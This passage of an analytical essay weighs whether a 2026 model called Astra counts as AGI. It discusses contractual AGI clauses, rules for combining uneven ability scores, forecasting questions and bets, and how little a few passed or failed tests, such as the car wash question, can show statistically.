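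The trend is more reliable than the exact horizon lengths. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, so a small change in its success rate would change the horizon greatly.

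A model with a week-long horizon may still be unable to do a week of somebody's job. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do with little background knowledge, and points out that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. The November update included some work of this kind. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Epoch found a similar weakness on open-ended tasks. But both groups study AI for a living, so their work is a small and unusual sample of the economy.

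### When the definition was in a contract

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause that gave the arrival of AGI legal consequences. The programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows the clause through the companies' announcements. In July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end at AGI, so the two companies needed a way to determine when it had arrived.

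The charter was too vague for the purpose. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement used a financial test, under which AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it is a different quantity. A narrow product could earn $100 billion if it were popular enough, and a company could build a general system and make nothing from it by giving it away.

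In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first. An independent panel makes sense because OpenAI would gain from a declaration and Microsoft would lose. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

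Two months later they removed AGI from the arrangement. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". OpenAI published the same terms. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had been removed, and The Decoder also reported its removal. Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI before calculating what the companies owed each other.

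The panel never had to rule on a declaration, so the episode doesn't show whether experts could have applied the definition. It suggests that two companies with billions at stake preferred fixed dates to testing whether experts could. With those dates in place, OpenAI lost nothing when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September.

### Slow adoption, protected jobs and physical work

Defenders of current models argue that Astra might be able to do most paid work without companies replacing staff with it everywhere, because firms adopt new technology slowly. OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people use them for a "capability overhang", and reports that a typical power user consumes seven times as much of the models' computing power as a typical user. The charter's criterion is whether AI outperforms people, which could be true before anyone acts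 on it, so employment figures are a poor test.

But slow adoption can also mean that the work isn't good enough. Hong and colleagues suggest this explanation for AI's modest economic impact, since output that meets 65% of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. We can separate the two explanations by looking at employers who have every reason to adopt AI and know how to use it. Epoch is one, and in its test it found one task it could partly hand over to AI. AI can still have large economic effects before it does whole jobs. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, which still employs researchers.

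Law and custom also complicate the test. A court would not accept a machine as a judge, however good its rulings, and in many countries only a licensed doctor may prescribe certain drugs. These rules restrict who may do the work, so it seems reasonable to ask how well an AI would do it if the law permitted. That question doesn't help with work that people value because a person does it. Todd excludes such tasks, including some types of art, when he describes the AI systems he thinks matter most. It is less clear whether to exclude teaching, nursing or selling, where human contact is only part of what the customer pays for. The more of this work one excludes, the easier it becomes for AI to do "most" of what is left.

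Physical work raises the same problem on a larger scale. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so on a literal reading no language model could pass without robots to clean, build and cook. Lacking robots has little to do with intelligence, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skills out. Todd treats remote work and physical work as separate milestones. This is probably the best solution, because the two could arrive years apart and would have different effects.

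Restricting the standard to computer work leaves out most jobs, though, as Mollick admits. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks "you can do with a computer", but in most jobs using a computer is one task among many. A site manager reads drawings and orders materials on a screen, then walks round the building to check the work against the drawings. Even if an AI could outperform her at everything she does on the screen, her employer would still need someone to check the building.

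## Whether a mixed record can be turned into a yes or no

A verdict on general intelligence needs a general rule for which strengths can make up for a failure and how many failures are too many. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its mathematics, or refuses to because of its office work, relies on such a rule, though few people state theirs. An employer can instead deal with missing skills case by case, for example by sending a person to walk round a building if the AI can't.

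### Ten scores, several verdicts

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a mark out of ten for each of ten mental abilities, which makes its results convenient for comparing the rules. The marks were 10, 10, 9, 7, 6, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0, with the zero for storing new memories. The table compares GPT-5 with two imaginary test-takers: a system that scores 5.7 on every ability, and a deaf adult who earns every mark that doesn't depend on hearing.

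| Rule | GPT-5 | Even system | Deaf adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 57% | 88% |
| Median | 50% | 57% | 100% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Abilities with full marks | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Hendrycks and colleagues average the scores. A point then counts the same wherever a system earns it, so full marks in mathematics can offset a zero in memory. Averaging makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity that every test measures with some error, because a surprising failure is then mostly measurement error, and averaging it with the other scores reduces its effect.

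Models' scores on different tests may be becoming less closely correlated. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a study of 591 models that found a strong general factor across 12 tests. But Reynolds also cites Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, in which one component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models had arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to confirm a trend, but if it is real, a model's average score is less informative than it used to be.

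Reynolds raises two further problems with adding scores. Five extra points in law may not represent the same improvement as five extra points in mathematics, even if both tests run from 0 to 100. Giving the tests equal weights doesn't give them equal influence, since the tests on which scores vary most have the most effect on the ranking. Whether a strength can offset a weakness also depends on the use. For a law firm, a system's skill at arithmetic doesn't make up for citing a case that can't be traced.

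The median describes a typical ability and ignores how extreme the best and worst scores are, which is a serious fault in a rule for judging uneven systems. If GPT-5's mark for storing memories rose from 0 to 4, its median would still be 50%.

Requiring a pass on every item makes each item a necessary condition for AGI, just as one serious fault fails a learner driver. ARC Prize's broadest standard applies the same rule to an unlimited list, since it requires that nobody can find a problem people can solve but AI can't. If a pass means full marks, GPT-5 and the deaf adult both fail, and so would most people.

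A minimum on each ability is more forgiving, because the bar can be low. It suits a view of the mind as an engine that needs every part to run. But GPT-5 fails any minimum above zero because it scores zero on memory, and the deaf adult fails because of hearing. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, has the same effect, since a single zero makes the result zero. Both rules treat a missing sense the same as an inability to retain anything, so they work only if every ability on the list is indispensable.

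Requiring a set number of the listed abilities assumes that no single one is essential. Philosophers call this kind of concept a cluster concept. Many games have a winner, a board or an opponent, but an activity can lack any one of these and still be a game. If the rule is at least half marks on eight of the ten abilities, the deaf adult passes with nine and GPT-5 fails with five. Both results seem right, but the rule would also pass a system that remembered nothing, as long as it excelled at everything else.

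A mixed rule avoids this by making a few abilities compulsory and letting the rest compensate for one another. Someone who thinks the capacity to learn makes up for most other gaps could require half marks on eight abilities, one of which must be storing new memories. The even system and the deaf adult would both pass. But somebody has to defend the choice of compulsory abilities on grounds other than the scores.

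Strict rules are also more sensitive to chance. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. It will pass all ten only 35% of the time, but at least eight 93% of the time. A rule that requires passing every test will therefore reject many systems that would have passed on another attempt.

### A proposed replacement for the average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere and that the plain average hides severe gaps. The proposed measure uses a family of averages in which one number, p, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

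M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 100 on one test and 25 on another, these four values are 62.5, 50, 40 and 25.

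Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. This lowers GPT-5's score to 24%, from an ordinary average that Fourati gives as 58%, and GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%. A system with equal scores on everything would get the same score either way.

When p is zero or less, a score of zero makes the formula break down or return zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. That is why the paper gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% when the exact answer is zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% instead of zero for storing memories, its geometric mean would have been about 39%, while its ordinary average would have risen by only a tenth of a percentage point. The combined measure is less sensitive, but it would still rise from about 22% with a true zero to about 36% with a score of 1%. It is hard to believe that the difference between remembering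 nothing and remembering almost nothing should matter so much, or that a memory test could measure it reliably.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides abilities, so anyone who wanted a lower score could keep dividing them until the model scored zero on one. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is a total of five parts, and the model scored zero on one of them, adaptation. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to those parts, the 70% becomes 19% or 5%, depending on the weights.

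Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24% by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. That was weak evidence even then, because the 24% score and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things. Later results make it weaker, since Astra scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2 although its network still stores no new memories.

Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the whole curve. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend publishing the profile. Both recommendations are sensible, but to get a yes or no, someone still has to decide which curves or profiles qualify.

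### Metaculus's two questions

A fair way to make that decision is to write down the conditions before anyone knows which systems will meet them. The forecasting website Metaculus had to do this because it scores people on whether their predictions come true.

Its easier question is when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system, which must meet four conditions. The system must pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. It must work out what pronouns refer to in sentences where only common sense gives the answer. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college-entrance exam. It must also learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

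Metaculus requires one system to meet all four criteria. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), but he credited them to three different models: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the pronoun test and GPT-4 for the SAT. Strictly, passes by different models can't be combined, though a more recent model could probably repeat all three.

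That left the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 makes it plausible that a current system could learn this one too, but those games don't change until the player acts, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. In mid-2026, forecasters gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for meeting the whole list, with a middle range from late September 2026 to November 2029. A rule that requires every item can stay unmet because one old video game is hard, or because nobody has a reason to run the test.

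The harder question omits the word "weakly". A copy of it on the play-money betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, quotes a condition that the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test. The judges can send text, images and audio, and are instructed to make the conversation difficult. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hands, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems.

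The remaining condition is an exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The system needs at least 75% in every subject and an average of at least 90%, so an excellent score in physics can make up for a mediocre one in law, but not for one below 75%. Metaculus doesn't let a system make up for failing one condition by doing well on the others. A system that could do everything except build the car would fail, which will seem odd to anyone who regards physical skill as separate from intelligence.

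In the same period, the median forecast for this question was November 2030, with a middle range from March 2028 to October 2036. The average date among traders on Manifold was in 2036. Part of the difference is that very late dates pull an average later but hardly affect a median.

A system that meets every condition on the list might still not persuade people that it is AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its author will feel comfortable using the term AGI for the first system that meets the conditions. Traders put a 76% chance on the list turning out too weak, though there were only a handful of them, so the figure means little. But the author makes a good point that a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself might satisfy every condition. Developers can also aim directly at the conditions once they are public.

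Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. That question was much easier to settle, and the answer was no. Even that sort of question would have been hard to settle for Astra, because a referee would have had to decide whether Brockman's hedged remarks were a claim.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Several are things ordinary people can do, such as following the plot of a new film, understanding a new novel beyond its literal words, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within a few hours. Others are professional tasks: writing short biographies without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing more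 than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who isn't an expert, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining three are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The bet requires an AI to do eight tasks, but only seven on the list don't require prize-winning work. An AI that could do all seven would still need to do something that very few people ever manage. Most people would fail too, since they can't write code or legal briefs, let alone win a Nobel. Chen and colleagues compare AI with an individual person, and by that standard the threshold is far too high for a definition of AGI. That isn't a fault in the bet, which was about how fast AI would improve.

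On 3 September 2026, the day Astra was released, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. He called his comments on Astra very tentative and complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. His count therefore covers earlier models and may have been out of date when he wrote it.

The strongest later evidence on any individual task is Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3, which is relevant to the video game task. But the bet covers almost any new game, including fast games with large worlds.

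The coding task is harder to judge. If Astra's week-long time horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, it falls short of the reliability the bet demands. For legal briefs, the best-known evidence is older. Reynolds cites an evaluation of legal research tools whose makers had advertised them as free of invented material. The tools invented material on more than 17% of queries. The evaluation didn't test Astra, but it shows why a judge shouldn't accept a developer's assurance.

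Astra's contribution to the theorem about prime numbers counts towards the discovery task only if the judges think it is of Nobel quality and that AI made it with little human help. The Pulitzer and Oscar tasks also depend on judgment, because whether a work deserves a prize is a matter of taste and real juries disagree. OpenAI's launch results include no direct test of whether Astra can follow a new film, interpret a new novel or write a reliable biography.

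Fixing the list of tasks in advance prevents people from changing it after seeing the results, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. Half of Marcus and Brundage's tasks need judges. The weak Metaculus question can be answered with almost no judgement, partly because its conditions are so narrow.

### Grades instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaces the single threshold with a grid of performance and breadth. The five performance levels are emerging, competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (the 90th percentile), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general. Deep Blue, for instance, counts as a virtuoso narrow system.

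The grid lets people call a system general without claiming that it performs well. In 2023 it placed the leading language models at "emerging AGI", the lowest general level, and reserved "competent AGI" for what most people had previously meant by AGI. Someone who says AGI arrived with early chatbots and someone who says it hasn't arrived yet could both be right if they mean different levels.

Autonomy is a separate scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises this separation because it makes clear that a system can reach a given level of AGI without acting on its own initiative, a point many other definitions leave unclear. The paper also reports DeepMind's warning that a system in use may perform below its theoretical level because people have trouble getting the best results from it.

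But the grades don't avoid the problem of combining results. The DeepMind researchers thought that models in 2023 were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but kept them at the emerging level because they weren't competent at most tasks. Judging whether a model is competent at most tasks requires a list of tasks to count, and DeepMind described what a good set of tests would have to include without supplying one. Astra may be at the virtuoso level in research mathematics and only competent, or worse, at office work, so its general level depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the list.

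Grades are still better than a yes or no. Narrowly missing a threshold lowers a system's label by one step instead of changing it from "general" to "narrow", and the label gives some information about how well the system performs.

### The argument that nothing could count

*The Relativity of AGI* denies that "human-level" has a fixed meaning. It treats AGI as relative to four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and memory. Unless all four are specified, the statement that a system is AGI is neither true nor false.

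It gives two ways of measuring generality once they are fixed: average performance over the tasks, and the highest level a system reaches on all but a small share of them. If GPT-5's ten abilities are treated as equally common tasks and it is allowed to fail 10% of them, its score on the second measure is 3 out of 10, because it gets at least 3 on nine of them. With a 20% allowance the score is 4, and with no allowance it is zero. The second measure therefore requires an explicit number for the tolerance for failure, which most people who argue about Astra never provide.

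The paper also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the measure is the average, shifting 1% of the weight to different tasks can change the average by at most one point, so only a system very close to the threshold would change category. The finding is more worrying if a "tiny change" means replacing tasks with others that look almost the same but are much harder for the system. A user who rewords a question may do this without noticing.

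No computer program could correctly classify every possible system as AGI or not, according to a further theorem. The same limit applies to almost any interesting claim about what software does, including whether it will ever crash, but engineers still test software and accept strong evidence in place of certainty. The paper's main point holds despite these replies, but it is a reason to give a more careful yes or no rather than to drop the question. For example, a person can say that Astra meets a certain standard on certain tasks with a certain budget.

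### Whom the label serves

Other critics think the problem is the term AGI itself. Siegler, who like Altman considers it a marketing term, cynically concludes that Brockman lost nothing by using it to promote Astra, since nobody could ever agree on a definition.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly that the language of artificial intelligence, including the term AGI, serves the people who promote and sell the technology. They say this language makes software that produces text sound like a developing mind and distracts from the harm that companies do with such software now. On this view, a debate about whether Astra qualifies is good publicity for OpenAI, whichever side wins.

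The statements by Brockman and Huang fit this account fairly well. But a word that is useful to promoters can still describe something. When Gubrud wrote about AGI in 1997, he was worried about war and had nothing to sell. People who fear that AI could escape human control also need a term for systems with very broad abilities.

The most practical form of the objection is that specific claims are more useful than a yes or no. "Astra completes 41% of these office workflows" is more informative than "Astra is AGI" or "Astra is not AGI." Someone choosing software doesn't need the label, and neither does a researcher comparing two models.

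### Vague borders and useful thresholds

Vagueness alone is a poor reason to give up a word. "Adult" is vague because people mature gradually, but there are clear adults and clear children, and the law sets an age to divide them. That age is somewhat arbitrary, but using it is better than asking a court to assess the maturity of everyone who signs a lease.

People can be ordered by age, so if two people are adults, anyone between them in age is too. But systems with uneven abilities can't be put in a single order like this. One may be better at mathematics and another at remembering, and there may be no fact about which is closer to AGI.

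Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared nearing AGI to nearing a region whose borders are vague. This comparison works better than a birthday, because people can approach a region from several sides. A driver heading for the Alps can't name the kilometre where they begin, but knows that Munich is closer than Hamburg and that Zermatt is well inside. Similarly, someone might reasonably say that Astra is much nearer to AGI than GPT-4 was, without being able to say whether it has crossed the border. The comparison supports Brockman's vaguer remarks more than his slogan, but it doesn't help anyone who has to act on a particular date.

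Forecasters need a definite criterion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The date by which full automation of human labour became as likely as not was 2116. These forecasts predate the models of 2026, but the 69-year gap shows how much wording can change a forecast, even when two definitions sound similar.

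Contracts and laws also need thresholds, but the threshold need not be AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft eventually replaced AGI with fixed dates in their agreement. A legislator could use the amount of computing power used to train a model, or the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Where the line goes should also depend on its purpose. The paper points out that a rule meant to trigger safety measures should apply early, even if that causes some false alarms. A rule for settling contracts or public claims has to be stricter, because a false alarm might cost one side billions. The same system could sensibly count as AGI under a safety law but not under a contract.

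### Judging the definitions themselves

The same paper proposes DAF-AGI, a way to compare definitions. It rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria: whether the definition supplies a test with a definite result, requires breadth, states whether the system must act on its own, specifies whom to compare the system with, and keeps the same meaning over time. The paper gives no total score because adding up the ratings would hide the disagreements that DAF-AGI is meant to expose.

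| Definition | Definite test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficient learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

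No definition scores high on every criterion. Beating people at many tasks is the easiest definition to satisfy and also the weakest, largely because the person making the claim can pick the tasks and the people afterwards. A definition with a low score is badly suited to settling public disputes, but it may still be right about intelligence.

A separate check is to ask who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who may change the rules and whether outsiders can challenge the verdict. This is a better response to Bender and Hanna's suspicion than ignoring it or abandoning the term. If a company has a financial interest in the verdict, someone else should certify it.

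The paper applies the scheme to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim can pass if AGI means beating people at a chosen set of tasks. It fails if the system must match the adult on all ten mental abilities, even though both definitions use the same adult for comparison. The paper also says the claim fails Chollet's test. That judgement relied on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the answer by that measure has since changed.

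A single author chose the definitions, scored them and judged the results, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores. Some ratings are debatable. For example, Chollet's definition gets a high mark for having a definite test, but ARC Prize declined to treat success on its own benchmark as AGI.

The questions are useful even if the scores aren't. Nobody could answer most of them from Brockman's remarks about Astra. Metaculus's four conditions are definite, and the systems' developers didn't write them, but they cover only a small sample of what people can do.

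## How much a handful of passed or failed tests can show

Most people who judged Astra in its first days gave it a few tasks of their own, rather than using a fixed list of conditions, and drew a conclusion about the whole model from the results. Some of these tests were imaginative and some took weeks, but they can support only limited conclusions, and simple arithmetic shows how limited.

### Reviewers' first tests of Astra

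In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) asked Astra to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, a task he has given to many other models. He ran it at five levels of reasoning effort and compared the results with drawings by three older OpenAI models. The test is easy to run, and anyone can judge the drawing. But a day later Willison (2026) spotted a pelican on a bicycle in OpenAI's own video for developers. The video shows that the company knows about the test, which makes a good pelican weaker evidence of a general ability to draw, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained Astra on pelicans.

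Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical work with it. Its writers built about a dozen tools, including four that replaced software they had been paying for, and trained a program to play a strategy board game. They concluded that Astra was a "fully capable" AI engineer. The relevant sample for judging reliability is the number of separate projects, which was far smaller than the number of tokens. The writers said they chose to write about Astra because OpenAI had given them the most generous trial limits, and they expected other companies' latest models to work in much the same way.

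The choice of tasks can determine the result in advance. The reviewer in Lenny's Newsletter's *GPT-6 Astra is a banger* reports that Astra succeeded at several projects that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had repeatedly failed, including 3D games and a hardware hack. Because the earlier models had failed these tasks, the results could reveal improvements but not declines. The Creator Economy reviewer instead used saved instructions that already worked on Sol and Fable. Astra kept ignoring some of the formatting rules for producing a podcast, even after he simplified them, and he called this close to a deal breaker. Both reports may be accurate, but neither reviewer could have learned from these tasks alone whether Astra was better overall.

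Retrying old failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose Sol could complete a certain project 30% of the time. It would fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, and the reviewer would list the project as something Sol can't do. If Astra then succeeded, some of the apparent progress would be luck. Running Sol again on the same day would help separate luck from real improvement, but few reviewers do this.

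Other reviews were mixed. *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* praises Astra's writing, consulting work and designs, but reports that Fable 5.1 did better on complicated apps and that Astra often added text and interface elements nobody had asked for. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two products.

Verdicts on AGI went much further. The forum commenter intenex reasoned that if Astra needed only a harness to nearly saturate ARC-AGI-3, then model and harness together must be "effectively AGI", at least in one sense of the term. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that the hype "moves far too quickly from performance on particular tests" to talk of an AGI era. It is just as easy to conclude too much from a failure. Marcus expected the early enthusiasm to fade because companies show new models to enthusiasts first, and he thinks this has often happened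 before.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. The post reached the forum Hacker News and attracted 943 comments, many about whether language models can work out things that people take for granted.

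Four answers from four chatbots are a small sample. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked 53 models the question with no other instructions. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. In a single run, 11 models chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and only five gave the right answer every time. The table shows five of the 53 models, with the range of true pass rates consistent with each model's ten runs.

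| Model | Single run | Ten more runs | Plausible true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Pass | 10 passes | 72–100% |
| GPT-5 | Pass | 7 passes | 40–89% |
| GLM-4.7 | Failure | 6 passes | 31–83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Pass | 5 passes | 24–76% |
| Sonar | Pass | 0 passes | 0–28% |

Someone who had tried each model once would have ranked Sonar above GLM-4.7. Sonar's pass was also misleading because it chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs, it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

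Models chose to drive in 106 of the 530 repeated calls, or 20%, almost the same as the 21% of models that passed the single run. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" on repetition, which is true of several individual models but not of the group. One run per model was enough to estimate the group's performance on this question, but it gave a poor estimate of any particular model's performance.

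In two runs described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level mathematics problems each time. It solved four problems in both runs and another four in only one. The total was the same, but someone who tested a single problem might have seen a success in one run and a failure in the other.

Wunderlich published the study for Opper, a company that runs a gateway to other companies' models and offers tools for supplying them with context. The article ends by recommending that kind of tool as a remedy, so Opper had an interest in making models look unreliable, but it published the full results for anyone to check. All 53 models predate Astra, so the study is not evidence about Astra.

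Some readers objected that people would fail the question too, so Opper had a data company, Rapidata, ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which passed seven times in ten, was about as reliable as the average human, but the two figures measure different things. Rapidata asked each person once and measured the share who got the question right. Most of those who did would presumably get it right again the next day. GPT-5's figure is how often one model got the same question right over repeated attempts, and its answer apparently varied between them.

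### What ten runs can and can't rule out

The human figure is precise to within about one percentage point because the sample was so large. GPT-5's isn't, since seven passes in ten are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. To see where those limits come from, suppose the true rate is p. Over many sets of ten runs, the model's score would vary around p with a standard deviation of

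√(p × (1 − p) ÷ 10)

and would land within 1.96 standard deviations of p roughly 95% of the time. If p were 40%, the standard deviation would be 15.5 percentage points. A score of 70% would then be 1.94 standard deviations too high, which is just close enough to count as ordinary luck. At 89% the same score is just close enough from the other direction. So ten runs could not tell whether GPT-5 usually failed this question or failed it only one time in nine.

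For an unbroken series of passes, there is a simpler calculation. If a model fails a share f of the time, its chance of passing n times in a row is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A model that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of passing five tests in a row. By the usual 5% standard, five straight passes therefore rule out only failure rates above 45%. A single pass rules out only rates above 95%, twenty straight passes rule out rates above 14%, and a hundred rule out rates above 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 straight passes, which is more tests than most reviewers are willing to run.

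The same calculation applies to failures. Wunderlich found 33 models that never chose to drive in ten runs and writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". Ten failures in a row are consistent with a pass rate as high as about one in four. Since all 33 models failed every time, most surely have a much lower rate, but the data can't show that any particular model's rate is zero. Sonar, one of the 33, had given the correct answer once before.

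These ranges account for luck in repeated runs of one set-up, but not for changes to the set-up, which can matter much more. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question with three system prompts. The model passed none of its 20 runs with one prompt, six of 20 with another and all 20 with the third. A reviewer who reports only "Sonnet failed" leaves out the system prompt, which decided the result.

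### The weight of a pass or a failure

A reviewer might be sure of a result and still not know how much it matters. The standard way to measure this is to ask how likely the result would be if the system were AGI, and how likely if it were not. The ratio of the two is called the likelihood ratio, and it determines how far the evidence should move someone's opinion:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

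If an AGI would pass a question 95% of the time and a lesser model would pass it 90% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 5% ÷ 10%, which halves the odds that the system is AGI. A pass has a ratio of 95% ÷ 90%, or about 1.06. Someone who started at even odds should lower their estimate to 33% after a failure but raise it only to 51% after a pass. It takes about 13 passes on such questions to offset one failure.

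This explains why failures on easy tasks attract so much attention, and the attention is partly justified. But one failure still leaves plenty of doubt, and even a hundred separate questions of this kind wouldn't remove it. If the system passed 95 of them, the average for an AGI, the combined evidence would favour AGI by only about five to one.

A test carries more weight when the two kinds of system would perform very differently.

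| Test | AGI passes | Lesser model passes | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 | × 0.5 |
| Car wash question | 71.5% | 20% | × 3.6 | × 0.36 |
| Ideal test | 95% | 5% | × 19 | × 0.05 |

The car wash figures use Wunderlich's results, treating the 10,000 people as generally intelligent and the 53 models as not. Both choices are debatable, since some of those models were small and Chen and colleagues would say that the best ones already had general intelligence. On these assumptions, the question was a fairly good test in February, when a pass more than tripled the odds that a model was generally intelligent. The question has been public since then. If developers have trained their models on it, almost any model will pass, and a pass will no longer be evidence of general intelligence.

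People rarely agree on the percentages because they don't agree on what AGI is. By ARC Prize's broadest standard, an AGI would never consistently fail a child's puzzle, so one confirmed case would rule a model out. Chen and colleagues allow for gaps, so by their standard the same failure would hardly change the odds that the model is AGI.

### Why failures spread

The likelihood ratio has to account for how the evidence reached the person judging it. A reader sees a screenshot of an absurd answer because somebody found it funny enough to post and other people found it funny enough to share, which is different from picking a question at random and watching the model get it wrong.

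If a system answers everyday questions correctly 99.9% of the time, a million prompts will produce about a thousand failures. A system ten times as reliable would produce about a hundred, still enough to fill an article. At least one failure is practically certain to turn up with either system, or with a much worse one, so the fact that someone posted a failure is hardly any evidence of how reliable a system is. The failure rate would help, but calculating it requires knowing how many prompts people tried without posting anything.

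In the car wash study, about 2,850 of the 10,000 people chose to walk, but nobody shared their answers one by one as proof that humans lack common sense. A model's wrong answer attracts attention partly because people expect better of the model and because anyone can reproduce the conversation.

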